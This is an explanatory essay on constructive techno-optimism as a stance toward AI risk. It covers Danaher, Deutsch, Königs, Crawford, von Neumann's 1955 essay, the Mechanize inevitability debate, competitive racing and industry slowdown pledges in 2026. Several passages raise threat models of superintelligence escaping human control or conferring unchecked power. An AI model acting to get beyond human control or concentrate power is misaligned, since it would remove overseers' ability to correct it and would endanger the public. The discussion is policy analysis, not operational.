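# Constructive optimism about technology as a stance toward AI risk, and its critics

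## What the stance says and what the dispute is about

Constructive optimism about technology is the view that technology, guided by deliberate human effort and good institutions, is the strongest means people have of making life better, and that its dangers are problems to solve with the same effort. Many critics agree that this describes most technology so far, but they doubt that it applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because a capable enough AI system might do harm that leaves nobody able to repair it. Writers have not settled on a name for the stance. The most common label, techno-optimism, is broader because it also includes people who expect technology to make things go well by itself.

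Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, stated the stance plainly in September 2019, when the journalist Brad Stone asked him what could be done about climate change. Bezos answered that when people get determined and set strong goals, "you can invent your way out of any box." The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism* (2022), treats the answer as a classic example of techno-optimism. It combines a conditional claim, that people can find a way out if they apply enough determination and ingenuity, with certainty that they will. Constructive optimism needs only the conditional claim.

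### Optimism that depends on effort

Danaher describes optimism as a stance, meaning a set of attitudes and beliefs that a person commits to over time. An optimist believes that the good does or will prevail over the bad, and a techno-optimist adds that technology plays a key role in this. The strongest version of techno-optimism is that the good is certain to prevail by a wide margin and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for it. The weakest is that the good may prevail by a small margin, with technology as an important contributor. Constructive optimists can differ on the odds, but they all think the result depends on agency, the capacity of people, alone or together, to choose goals and act to reach them.

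Climate change shows how constructive optimism differs from some views that sound similar. A complacent person assumes that engineers somewhere will deal with it, and does nothing. A technological determinist thinks the course of technology is largely beyond human control, and so may expect cheap clean energy to arrive whatever anyone decides. Danaher notes that determinism appeals to optimists with a low opinion of human nature, who find it hard to rest their hopes on human choices. A utopian looks forward to a final state in which the energy problem, and perhaps every other serious problem, has been solved for good. A constructive optimist thinks clean energy will come if people pay for the research, build the plants and change the rules that stand in the way, and expects the new energy system to bring problems of its own.

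The textbook division between optimists and pessimists does not match the dispute over AI very well, because someone can be optimistic about technology as a whole and still be very afraid of one technology. Oxford University Press' *A Critical Attitude to Technology* describes the optimist as someone who admits that some technologies have turned out badly but thinks modern technology as a whole has brought enormous benefits, and the pessimist as someone who questions the overall value of technological progress.

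Several authors have developed versions of the stance, or positions close to it, over the past two decades:

- Max More, in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a new technology, while ranking irreversible harms above passing ones. More's first draft grew out of a summit in 2004.
- The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), argued that people can solve any problem the laws of nature allow them to solve, given the right knowledge.
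- Danaher (2022) defended a modest techno-optimism that rests on collective human agency.
- The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, argued for accelerationism, the deliberate speeding up of technological development as a whole.
- Vitalik Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc: speeding up mainly the technologies that protect people and do not concentrate power. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain platform.
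- Jason Crawford, in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, serialised from 2024, argued for solutionism, which means admitting problems fully while working on the assumption that people can solve them. In December 2025 Crawford announced that MIT Press would publish a revised version.

Andreessen is the hardest of these to place. He denies being a utopian and calls people "the masters of technology", which implies that they have agency. But he also describes technology and markets as a single machine that spirals upward without end, which leaves people little to decide except whether to get in its way. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that predates the manifesto, leans further towards determinism. Beff (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starts from thermodynamics and describes life as matter that rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings.

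### The terms of the dispute over AI

In late 2026 the best AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. Methods for directing and monitoring them are imperfect.

The dispute is mainly about what comes after such systems. Superintelligence means an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, limits this to tasks where "better" has a reasonably clear meaning and humans are not already near the ceiling, which excludes noughts and crosses. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the lower standard of matching an intelligent person across the same range. Some researchers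 reject the idea of superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it incoherent as usually conceived, and expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations. Anyone who agrees with them will reject much of the case for treating AI as an exception.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Nielsen argues that alignment would not be enough to make AI safe. An obedient superintelligence would do what its operator asked, and the operator might be a dictator, or a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the doomsday cult that tried in the 1980s and 1990s to obtain weapons for killing nearly all humans. On this view, the main concern is how much power the system confers, whether a person or the system itself holds it. The argument is strong against any optimism that rests on alignment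 alone. It has less force against optimists who also count on institutions to keep power in check, though they then have to say which institutions could do it.

An irreversible loss, such as any death, is a harm that no later knowledge or effort can repair. Andreessen claims that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and if he is right, those losses are irreversible too. Both sides can therefore point to irreversible losses, but people focused on AI risk worry about harms that also remove the people and institutions that would otherwise learn from them.

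The gravest harm of this sort is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The latter includes some forms of lock-in, a lasting arrangement of power or values that later generations cannot change. For example, a government that used AI to watch every citizen and relied on automated forces that never mutinied might become impossible to remove. Nobody would have to die for its rule to last, and whether this was an existential catastrophe would depend on how bad life under it was.

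If a wrong choice could be permanent, waiting has option value, which is the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. But waiting also delays the technology's benefits, and it can be dangerous if the hazard rate (the probability per year of a catastrophe, given that it has not happened yet) is already high for other reasons, such as nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. In that case, a technology that lowers the hazard rate may be worth some risk.

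The risk-focused position holds that avoiding catastrophe from superintelligence should take priority over gaining its benefits soon. People can hold this position and still be optimistic about technology, and even about AI. A contributor to *The technology bucket error*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines someone who puts the odds of catastrophe from AI at 10% and expects the other 90% to lead to "amazing and abundant worlds". This person could still believe that technology is generally good. The contributor nonetheless finds 10% far too high, given the stakes and the difficulty of changing course. The figures are only illustrative, but the example shows that two people can agree on how likely a good outcome is and disagree completely about what to do.

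The same person can also be both hopeful and fearful about AI. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compares AI systems to strange creatures that people would rather believe are a pile of clothes on a chair. He thinks people must first admit that the creatures are real to have a chance of taming them.

### Von Neumann's essay of 1955

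Both sides' arguments go back to an essay that John von Neumann published in *Fortune* in June 1955. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, he asked whether civilisation could cope with the powers it was acquiring. He had helped to found game theory and modern computing, had worked on the atomic bomb, and was by then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

Von Neumann thought industrial society had lost a safety factor. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, new technology had created severe tensions, and societies had accommodated them by expanding over more territory and into larger political units. Human habits and reaction times set the pace of an army or a firm, so people mostly used faster machines to run larger ones in the same time. This expansion must end once operations cover the whole earth, and he thought that point had nearly come.

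Von Neumann gave more space to climate control than to nuclear weapons, the obvious example. He wrote that spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over an ice field would reduce the sunlight it reflected, melting the ice and changing the local climate, for an investment he compared to that of building the railways. The knowledge behind even the most constructive scheme would also be useful for climatic warfare, and measures in one region could alter the weather a quarter of the way around the globe. He concluded that the power of technology was dangerous in itself ("Its danger is intrinsic"), and that the more useful a technique was, the more destabilising it could be.

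He then rejected the apparent remedy of banning the dangerous inventions. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Military secrecy attempts a similar separation, and he estimated that it succeeds for perhaps half a decade, but a ban would have to last much longer. It would also have to cover the whole world, because anyone who broke it would gain a military advantage, and no authority could enforce it everywhere unless nations had already resolved their conflicts. He thought the most important reason was cultural, since people in industrial societies would not accept such a restraint unless the disasters they feared had already happened.

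Von Neumann would have preferred an end to war but doubted that it was coming. He thought the remaining option was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He offered no recipe beyond three human qualities, "patience, flexibility, intelligence", and took some comfort that humans had come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble". The magazine's introduction to him called his outlook "constructive pessimism".

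Von Neumann thought energy might be free within a few decades and expected large interventions in the climate by then too, but neither happened. His general argument holds up fairly well despite these errors, partly because he warned that most first guesses about the effects of technology are wrong. A more serious difficulty is that a sequence of small decisions is a safeguard only while the mistakes are also small enough for people to notice and correct before the next decision. He did not show that this would always be so, and his own account of nuclear war gives a reason for doubt, since he thought even minor inventions might prove decisive before anyone could devise a countermeasure.

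A constructive optimist can take from the essay that useful knowledge ordinarily brings danger, that prohibition is unlikely to work and that intelligent adjustment has worked before, while a risk-focused reader can take from it that the danger is intrinsic and there is no room left for error. The forum post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* likens von Neumann's advice to what AI alignment research has been trying to do. Another forum writer, introducing the essay in *Can we survive technology by John von Neumann*, admires it but disagrees with several of its conclusions, and notes that von Neumann seems to think it hopeless to develop safe technologies ahead of dangerous ones. If he was right, that is a serious problem for Buterin's proposal.

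Nielsen builds on the essay but suggests its reassurance might not extend to superintelligence. He agrees that people have dealt surprisingly well with the problems technology has created, and if superintelligence were not in prospect, he would probably leave the worry to future generations. But he thinks superintelligence could speed up the arrival of dangerous technologies and could become a threat itself.

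### Three positions compared

The table places constructive optimism between the risk-focused position and unconditional accelerationism, the view that people should speed up all technology, including AI. Authors do not always fit in one column. Buterin, for example, shares the constructive optimist's confidence in technology in general, but thinks AI is fundamentally different from other technology and requires unusual care.

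| | Unconditional accelerationism | Constructive optimism | Risk-focused position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people steer technology? | Its advocates waver. Andreessen calls people its masters but trusts markets to set the direction; Beff starts from physics. | Yes, to a meaningful extent, if they make the effort and build the institutions. | At present, yes, though imperfectly. They could lose the ability once superintelligence exists. |
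| Is caution mainly a cost? | Yes. Delay costs lives. | Often, but some precautions are part of solving the problem. | For most technology, perhaps. For superintelligence, no. |
| Can mistakes with superintelligence be corrected? | Yes, with more technology. | Probably, if people prepare for them; authors differ on how far AI is a special case. | Possibly not. One mistake could be final. |
| What should be built first? | Whatever advances fastest, with AI among the priorities. | Solutions to known problems, and the institutions to manage new ones; for Buterin, protective technology. | Reliable alignment and control, before superintelligence. |

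## The philosophical case for optimism grounded in human agency

Danaher gives the fullest philosophical defence of a stance like constructive optimism, but it is a modest one. He thinks a robust defence of techno-optimism is impossible because it would require knowledge of the future that people do not have. He instead looks for versions that a reasonable person could hold, and settles on one in which technology makes things go well only if people act together to bring that about.

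### What a techno-optimist has to show

For Danaher, an optimist must believe that the good outweighs the bad, so expecting some improvement is not enough. Danaher imagines a future just as bad as a bad present, except that everyone gets an extra ice cream each week, and points out that this gives nobody a reason for optimism. The optimist's belief may be about the present, the future, or both. Someone who thinks life is good now but fragile can therefore be an optimist and mainly want to protect what exists.

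Danaher places a moderate version of optimism between the strong version, which holds that the good is certain to triumph, and the view that it merely could. The moderate version holds that the good will more likely than not prevail, by a moderate margin, and that technology will play an important part. People can also mix elements of these versions, as Bezos did when he combined the strong version's certainty with a need for determination.

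Danaher gives a template that an argument for any of these versions should follow. It extends an analysis of optimism that the philosopher Margaret Boden published in 1966:

1. If the good probably prevails over the bad, now or in the future, and technology probably plays a key role in this, then techno-optimism is the correct stance.
2. The present or future facts are probably such and such (the facts premise).
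3. Certain agreed values are the test of whether the good prevails (the values premise).
4. By those values, the facts probably mean that the good prevails (the evaluation premise).
5. Technology probably plays a key role in making this true (the technology premise).

His main example is Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Pinker's facts are trends over the past 250 to 300 years in areas such as life expectancy, child mortality, poverty and democracy. His values are the ones those trends measure, and his evaluation is that life has become far better by nearly all of them. Pinker treats technology as an immediate cause of the improvement, and reason, science and humanism as the deeper causes. An argument about the future has to rely on predictions instead of past trends. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, and their argument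 depends on inventions that don't exist yet.

### Five critiques and Danaher's replies

One critique is that people disagree about what a good life is. A critic may prefer simple pleasures to a higher income, or think that very long lives would be dull and unequally shared. Danaher suggests that optimists answer with "pluralistic overwhelm", showing improvement on so many values at once that the critic must either give in or deny that anything has value. But a critic can welcome all of these improvements and still care more about something they leave out.

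The treadmill critique, which Danaher takes from the philosopher Nicholas Agar, is that people get used to each improvement and become dissatisfied again. Danaher replies that this is true of subjective satisfaction but of few other goods. A person who lives to 150 is better off than one who dies at 70, even if the extra years come to seem normal.

Environmental critics argue that progress uses up finite resources and so cannot last. Optimists point to products that now need less material, such as the aluminium drinks can, which weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams in 2011. The critics reply that total material use often rises even when each product needs less. Danaher does not settle this dispute, but he notes that optimism need not depend on economic growth and that economies have changed their material base before. He finds it harder to answer a cosmic version of the critique,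 that the universe will eventually run down whatever anyone does, and can reply only that physics may be incomplete.

Danaher largely accepts the insufficiency critique, which holds that machines and materials alone give no grounds for optimism. People have to invent them, and can use them for harm, as with the nuclear bomb. A society also needs ways to generate ideas, select among them and turn the chosen ones into things. Markets select for profit, democracies for what the majority wants, science for what other researchers can replicate, and legal systems for what fits the rules. Danaher admits that none of these selects specifically for ideas that make the good prevail. Ideas also need material technology to be realized, and the helicopter Leonardo da Vinci sketched could not fly. Danaher concludes that institutions and material technology are both necessary but neither is sufficient.

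Danaher regards the irrationality critique as the most serious of the five, and calls it "in a sense, unassailable". Optimism about the future depends on predicting technology, which people do badly. Michael Keary, for example, found that models of climate policy often assume smooth technological progress, although past progress came in bursts and some breakthroughs depended on luck. The philosopher Alexander Wilson goes further and likens techno-optimism to superstition. Without reliable probabilities, Wilson argues, a call to be optimistic makes sense only if the future can somehow act backward in time to reward people for their attitude.

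Danaher's most cautious answer is that if the good prevails today, optimists need only keep society close to its present course, which is a practical task and requires no faith in unknown inventions. This argument works better for a slow-moving problem than for a technology that might change the course altogether. He also says that pessimists are just as short of reliable probabilities. This is true, but the two mistakes can still do unequal harm, because a wrongly pessimistic society may lose years of benefit, while a wrongly optimistic one may lose something it cannot get back.

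Danaher's main answer is that belief can affect the future through action. People who think they can reach a goal are more likely to make realistic plans and carry them out. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti bases her account of optimism on psychological studies of this effect in individuals, and she stresses that belief without action does nothing. Danaher extends her account from individuals to humanity.

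### The four claims of the modest version

The resulting view consists of four claims:

1. It is reasonable to believe that technology possibly, and perhaps probably, plays a key role in making the good prevail.
2. Whether it does so depends to a meaningful extent on collective human agency, which includes choosing the right goals, making the effort and building the necessary institutions.
3. Believing that people can achieve this together makes success more likely, because it makes them more likely to act in the right ways.
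4. People should therefore cultivate this belief and act on it.

Hardly anyone in the dispute over AI would deny that technology may play a key role. The claim about belief is more contentious because it generalizes from one person to many. A student who believes she can finish a degree may study harder, and she is the one who gets the degree. In a society, confidence can push people in different directions. A company that feels sure it can handle a dangerous technology may build it faster, while a regulator with the same confidence may demand more tests. Danaher wants people to be confident about acting together towards good goals, but optimism alone does not give them shared goals or a way to act together.

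The step from "this belief helps" to "people should cultivate it" also requires assuming that the belief does not do comparable damage elsewhere. If confidence makes people work harder on a problem but careless about the worst outcome, the net effect could be bad. Danaher asks people to act on their optimism cautiously and sensibly, but the four claims include no standard for how much caution is sensible.

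Constructive optimism holds that technology is the strongest means people have of making life better. The claims do not establish this either, since Danaher argues only that technology plays a key role. If institutions and material technology are both necessary, the argument gives no reason to rank one above the other.

A constructive optimist could respond by counting institutions as a kind of technology. Danaher sees some merit in this, but he also reports the worry that it stretches the word to absurdity, since an institution set up to oppose technology would then be technology too. It would also make the optimist's claim nearly empty, because almost anything people use to improve life would count. A better response is that extra effort put into technology currently does more good than the same effort put into politics, education or moral reform. That claim is substantial and may be true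 in medicine or energy, but it needs evidence that Danaher does not try to provide.

### A small chance of losing everything

All five critiques concern whether the good will prevail, or whether anyone can know that it will. None of them addresses the chance of irreparable loss that remains even if the good is likely to prevail. Danaher lists existential threats among the worries that make some optimists protective of the present, and reports that some environmentalists believe growth has already done irreversible damage, but he does not use either point to object to optimism about a technology that will probably turn out well.

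The philosopher Peter Königs objected in a short reply published the same year, beginning with the definition of techno-optimism. He argues that someone who firmly believes technology will make the world much better is surely a techno-optimist, even if she has never considered whether the good in the world outweighs the bad. People mostly argue about techno-optimism to decide whether to encourage or restrain technology, and for that they need to know whether it will improve things.

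But they rarely know this for certain, so Königs proposes what he calls the refined improvement account. On this account, an optimist about a technology believes that people should prefer its arrival to the status quo, given how likely and how desirable each of its possible outcomes is.

Königs then imagines a technology with about an 80% chance of doing good on balance and about a 20% chance of causing human extinction. He says these odds are grounds for pessimism, even though the good outcome is four times as likely. He thinks that if somebody called them a reason to be optimistic about AI, people would take it as a cynical joke.

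Danaher's template appears to lead to the opposite conclusion, that techno-optimism is the correct stance in this example, because the good will probably prevail and technology will probably play a key role. Because the template requires only that the good will "probably" prevail, a 20% chance of extinction counts the same as a 20% chance of disappointment. Danaher could object that his subject is technology as a whole and that Königs is describing a single invention, but the problem would largely remain, because if one invention can cause human extinction, so can technology as a whole.

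Königs is right about this, but his account leaves out the option of waiting. He compares a technology's arrival with the status quo, which may carry dangers that the technology would remove. He also admits that he cannot say how small the risk of extinction must be before people should welcome superintelligent AI.

Danaher's concern with agency is relevant here because people may be able to change the odds. If ten years of work on safety could cut the 20% to a fraction of 1%, someone might be pessimistic about the technology as it stands but optimistic about what people can make of it, and would want the safety work done first. Königs's account helps people decide whether to welcome a technology, and Danaher's claims give them a reason to try to improve it. Both are useful in practice only if people have some control over what gets built and when.

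### The claim that nobody steers technology

In October 2025, three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, denied that people have much of this control. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley rather than a ship's captain choosing a course. Barriers can delay the stream but not stop it. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives ensure that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever they decide now.

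Barnett and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. The first is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The second is that separate societies arrive at similar solutions. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they met people who had built irrigation systems, street grids, a currency and a tax bureaucracy without any contact with Europe. As an example from AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a language model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

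The authors conclude that people cannot forgo a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. The obvious counterexamples are technologies that people have restricted, such as nuclear energy and human cloning. The essay answers that coal, oil and gas can replace nuclear energy. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. A country that cloned people would wait decades for any advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little.

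They put full automation of work in this class. They argue that machines that replace workers will outcompete machines that assist them in the long run. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms without people. They also think full automation is desirable because of the wealth and medical advances it would bring, so they want to hasten it.

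Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, answered the essay point by point in *Technocalvinism*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute, which supports technologists working on AI for human flourishing. He named the Mechanize view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who will be saved. Drago accepts that inventions depend on earlier inventions but denies that this fixes their order. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. He argues that the lack of draught animals does not fully explain this, since people can push carts themselves. Builders also lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

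Drago also thinks the argument is unfalsifiable. Whether people develop a technology early or never develop it, the argument's defenders can say that it offered no decisive advantage. The criticism is partly fair. Nobody has a measure of "decisive advantage" independent of what people went on to build, and the essay sets no date by which cloning should have arrived. But the claim does rule out all capable states and firms giving up a technology they could see was quickly and hugely profitable.

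His best example is renewable energy. Wind and solar power long cost more than fossil fuels, but governments and investors supported them through years of losses, and both became cheaper as producers gained experience. Barnett and colleagues concede that people can restrain a technology when they have a good substitute, and in this case people deliberately created one. Drago wants AI developers to do the same with tools that make workers more capable, including AI systems that each serve one person and specialised systems for science. He expects demand from people who want to stay employed, and he notes that AI depends on a small number of researchers who could choose to work on such tools.

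It is uncertain whether these tools could keep up with full automation, as Drago acknowledges. His case relied partly on the weakness of autonomous systems in 2025, when he could cite predictions of "stumbling agents". Agents have since completed a day's software work, which makes that part of his case less persuasive. But the tools could give people more choice without outperforming full automation everywhere, and solar power also looked uncompetitive for decades before it became competitive.

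Drago is less convincing when he says that people who truly believed in inevitability would not need to recruit engineers. Barnett and colleagues think full automation is inevitable but that its timing can change, so they can consistently recruit people to bring it forward. This concession weakens their position on AI risk, because if people can influence the timing, they can also delay automation and use the extra time to make the technology safer. Even if full automation is unavoidable in the long run, it could go much better in 2045 than in 2030.

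The founders also argue that automation is desirable, which its inevitability would not be enough to show. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize replies that governments already redistribute income on a large scale and would continue to. Drago objects that people who no longer produce anything of value would have little power to insist on redistribution. He adds that people are responsible for what they choose to build, whatever their incentives.

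The record on nuclear weapons is more mixed than the Mechanize essay suggests. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. He also lists weapons that states never built, including a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that appeared and forget the proposals that did not. Nuclear weapons exist, so his cases do not refute the claim that somebody will build any sufficiently useful technology, but they show that people have influenced how many states have such weapons and what kinds they build.

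### Competition without inevitability

Strict determinism is therefore hard to defend. But collective agency could fail even if nothing is inevitable, because anyone who declines to take the next step may lose out to competitors. Allan Dafoe, who leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described this problem in a 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Historians who oppose determinism often say that technology only opens a door, but Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through". A group may ignore a useful technology for a while, but if another group gains an advantage by adopting it, the first must eventually follow or lose its resources to the second.

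His main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, the government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and handed over white flags for the Japanese to use when they wanted a bombardment to stop. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Japan had made a real choice about technology, but the choice lasted only while stronger countries left it alone.

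Dafoe thinks this explains why scholars disagree about determinism. Scholars who study a single invention closely see people arguing and making choices, but competition is hard for them to see because wars are rare. Scholars who study centuries find trends that no one seems to have chosen. Both groups can be right, because many free choices can add up to a predictable result when competition removes the groups that chose differently.

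Dafoe admits that few cases are as clean as Japan's. Japan's case also shows the limits of one country's agency more than the limits of humanity's, since the Japanese had no agreement with the Americans that Perry could break. If every serious rival joined an agreement, none would be left outside to coerce the others. Dafoe says that with good enough global coordination, people could use AI only as far as they trusted it, even if alignment were incomplete. Jan Kulveit makes a related point against the Mechanize essay in a post on the forum LessWrong. Kulveit concedes that humanity is not a very coordinated agent at present, but argues that its ability to act as one could grow and that determinists leave this out.

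Whether belief in joint action makes success more likely, as Danaher claims, depends on what the competitors want. Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to race or slow down. If each would rather slow down with the other than race ahead alone, they race only because each doubts the other, and justified trust could stop them. Danaher's claim is plausible in this case. But if each would rather race whatever the other does, a company that believes its rival will slow down will still race, and only penalties or outside enforcement can change the result.

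Beliefs can also make competition worse. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who think AGI is certain to come feel great pressure to get there first. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This is Danaher's self-fulfilling belief working in the opposite direction, and it gives optimists about human agency a practical reason to challenge claims of inevitability. But Dafoe's caution applies to these optimists too. He warns that people given a naive picture of what they can change may spend their effort where competition will undo it.

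In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement relevant to which of the two situations those companies are in. It warns that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond human understanding or control. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create those tools.

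On 12 September the heads of rival companies went further, and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks, but now thought that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

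These statements suggest that the companies would slow down if they could trust one another, but a company that intended to race would also have reason to make them. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that Anthropic had committed, without waiting for others, to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and that OpenAI had promised to do the same. OpenAI also said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. None of this amounts to a slowdown. The companies still had commercial reasons to compete, President Trump had pushed back, and the White House did not want to lose the American lead over China.

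Maas's survey gives further reason for doubt, because AI lacks features that made restraint easier in the past. Some abandoned technologies would have taken years to build and earned nothing along the way, or belonged to a single institution that could cancel them. AI makes money at every stage, and many organisations develop it. Amodei's own plan reflects the difficulty. He thinks rival governments could most easily agree to ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and would find it harder to agree on testing models before release. He expects a speed limit on self-improving AI to be the hardest to agree on, although it would do the most to delay superintelligence.

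## The argument that every problem can be solved with enough knowledge

Deutsch argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they have the right knowledge. He concludes that they need not fear insoluble problems, which even a perfectly coordinated world could not solve. This claim is much bolder than any in Danaher's modest defence. Pinker used a version of it as the epigraph to *Enlightenment Now*, and in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)* he credits Deutsch with providing a rational basis for expecting progress.

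### The principle of optimism

Deutsch, in *The Principle of Optimism*, an extract from the ninth chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*, puts his conclusion in one sentence: "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." He uses "evil" broadly, for anything from a disease to a war. His argument has three steps:

1. If the laws of physics permit some change in the world, only a lack of knowledge can make it technologically impossible.
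2. The laws of physics do forbid some things, such as prophesying what people will discover, but these prohibitions are not in themselves evils.
3. Nothing sets a fundamental limit on the knowledge people can create.

The first step relies on an argument from earlier in the book. Suppose no law of physics forbade some change, but people could never achieve it, whatever they knew. That would be a regularity in nature, and Deutsch thinks every regularity has an explanation. The explanation would be a law of physics or would follow from one, so the laws would forbid the change after all.

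Deutsch applies this to medicine. A sick person is a physical object, and no law of physics rules out turning that object into the same person in good health, so a cure can be found. The exception is brain damage that has destroyed the information making up the patient's personality. He regards ageing as the same general type of problem as disease, complex by present standards but finite.

The second step is less secure, and Deutsch presents it as an assumption. Danaher discusses a cosmic critique which holds that the universe must eventually run down. If that is right, at least one law of physics may be an evil, though this hardly matters to a dispute about the next few decades.

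Deutsch intends the principle mainly to explain why people fail, and he doesn't use it to make forecasts. When John F. Kennedy argued for the moon landings in 1962, the rocket required alloys that nobody had invented, so nobody could calculate the odds of success. Deutsch thinks people could still rationally expect the mission to work, because every obstacle was a matter of knowing how to overcome it. He adds that people are not necessarily unlikely to solve a hard problem, since mathematicians regularly solve hard problems and ignore easy ones they find dull.

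Deutsch's principle avoids the critique that Danaher found most serious, that people predict technology badly. But deciding what to do about a dangerous technology requires estimating the odds, as Königs showed with his example of a 20% chance of extinction, and the principle does not provide any. In Horgan's interview *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch says he also expects progress to continue, but the principle does not prove that it will.

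He illustrates the optimist's attitude with a traditional story. A prisoner facing execution wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. During the year the king might die, the prisoner might escape, or he might learn a conjuring trick that makes the horse seem to talk. Each is unlikely, but he needs only one. With twenty independent chances, each with a probability of 5%, he would have about a 64% chance of at least one succeeding. But if he faced twenty equally probable, independent threats to his life, there would also be about a 64% chance of at least one striking.

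### Guesses and the correction of errors

Deutsch takes much of his account of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper. He thinks people begin with a conjecture, a guess at an explanation, then look for errors in it, discard or repair what fails, and start again from a better guess. *Book review the beginning of infinity*, a post on LessWrong, explains that he rejects inductivism, the older view that people gain knowledge by observing the world and generalising from what they see.

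Deutsch argues that a good explanation must be hard to vary as well as testable. One of his examples is the Greek myth that winter comes because a goddess is grieving for her daughter. The myth is testable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which a traveller could check. But a different god with a different grievance would explain winter just as well. The tilt of the earth's axis is a better explanation because nobody can change its details so freely and still account for the seasons.

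Biological evolution also corrects errors, since organisms with harmful variations tend to leave fewer descendants. Deutsch says, in a passage reproduced by the writer Nat Eliason, that knowledge is very unlikely to arise except through evolution or thought. According to another passage, in Goodreads' *The Beginning of Infinity Quotes*, no one can create unlimited knowledge without error correction.

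Nobody can know today what people will discover next year, because knowing it would mean having discovered it already. Deutsch therefore rejects both blind optimism, which is acting as if one knew that bad outcomes will not happen, and blind pessimism, which is avoiding everything not known to be safe. He equates blind pessimism with the precautionary principle.

He also thinks institutions play a large part in progress. The most important knowledge they can contain, in his view, is how to detect and remove errors, including how to replace powerful people while they are still healthy. But he believes societies with a strong tradition of criticism have been rare. Athens and Florence had one for a time, and he guesses that every such period soon ended except the one that began with the Enlightenment. If he is right, societies capable of solving their problems have usually lost that ability.

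### Crawford's solutionism

Crawford turns a similar outlook into advice for people who build things. In his wider philosophy, techno-humanism, he values science, technology and industry because they promote human well-being, and he sees progress as growth in human agency, meaning what people can choose and achieve. He thinks AI could greatly increase this agency by helping people learn any subject or start any business, if "we get AI right".

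In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, Crawford follows Deutsch in expecting every solution to bring new problems. Electricity caused fires and cars caused smog, but he does not think either problem cancelled out the advance. He asks whether the new problem is better to have than the old one, and whether people can solve it. With most inventions an unsolved problem would be a nuisance, but superintelligence could create one that wipes out everything gained so far.

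In *Why I'm a Proud Solutionist*, written for MIT Technology Review, Crawford wrote that people should be "neither optimists nor pessimists, but solutionists". He describes complacent people as playing down a problem, and defeatists as admitting it but doubting that anyone can solve it. Solutionists admit the problem, investigate at the first sign of trouble and work on a solution.

Crawford also distinguishes his view from techno-solutionism, the belief that every problem has a technological solution. Seat belts and air bags made roads safer, but so did driving licences, driver education and moral campaigns against drunk driving. He counts law, education and culture as sources of solutions in their own right. Like Danaher, he gives no general reason for ranking technology above them.

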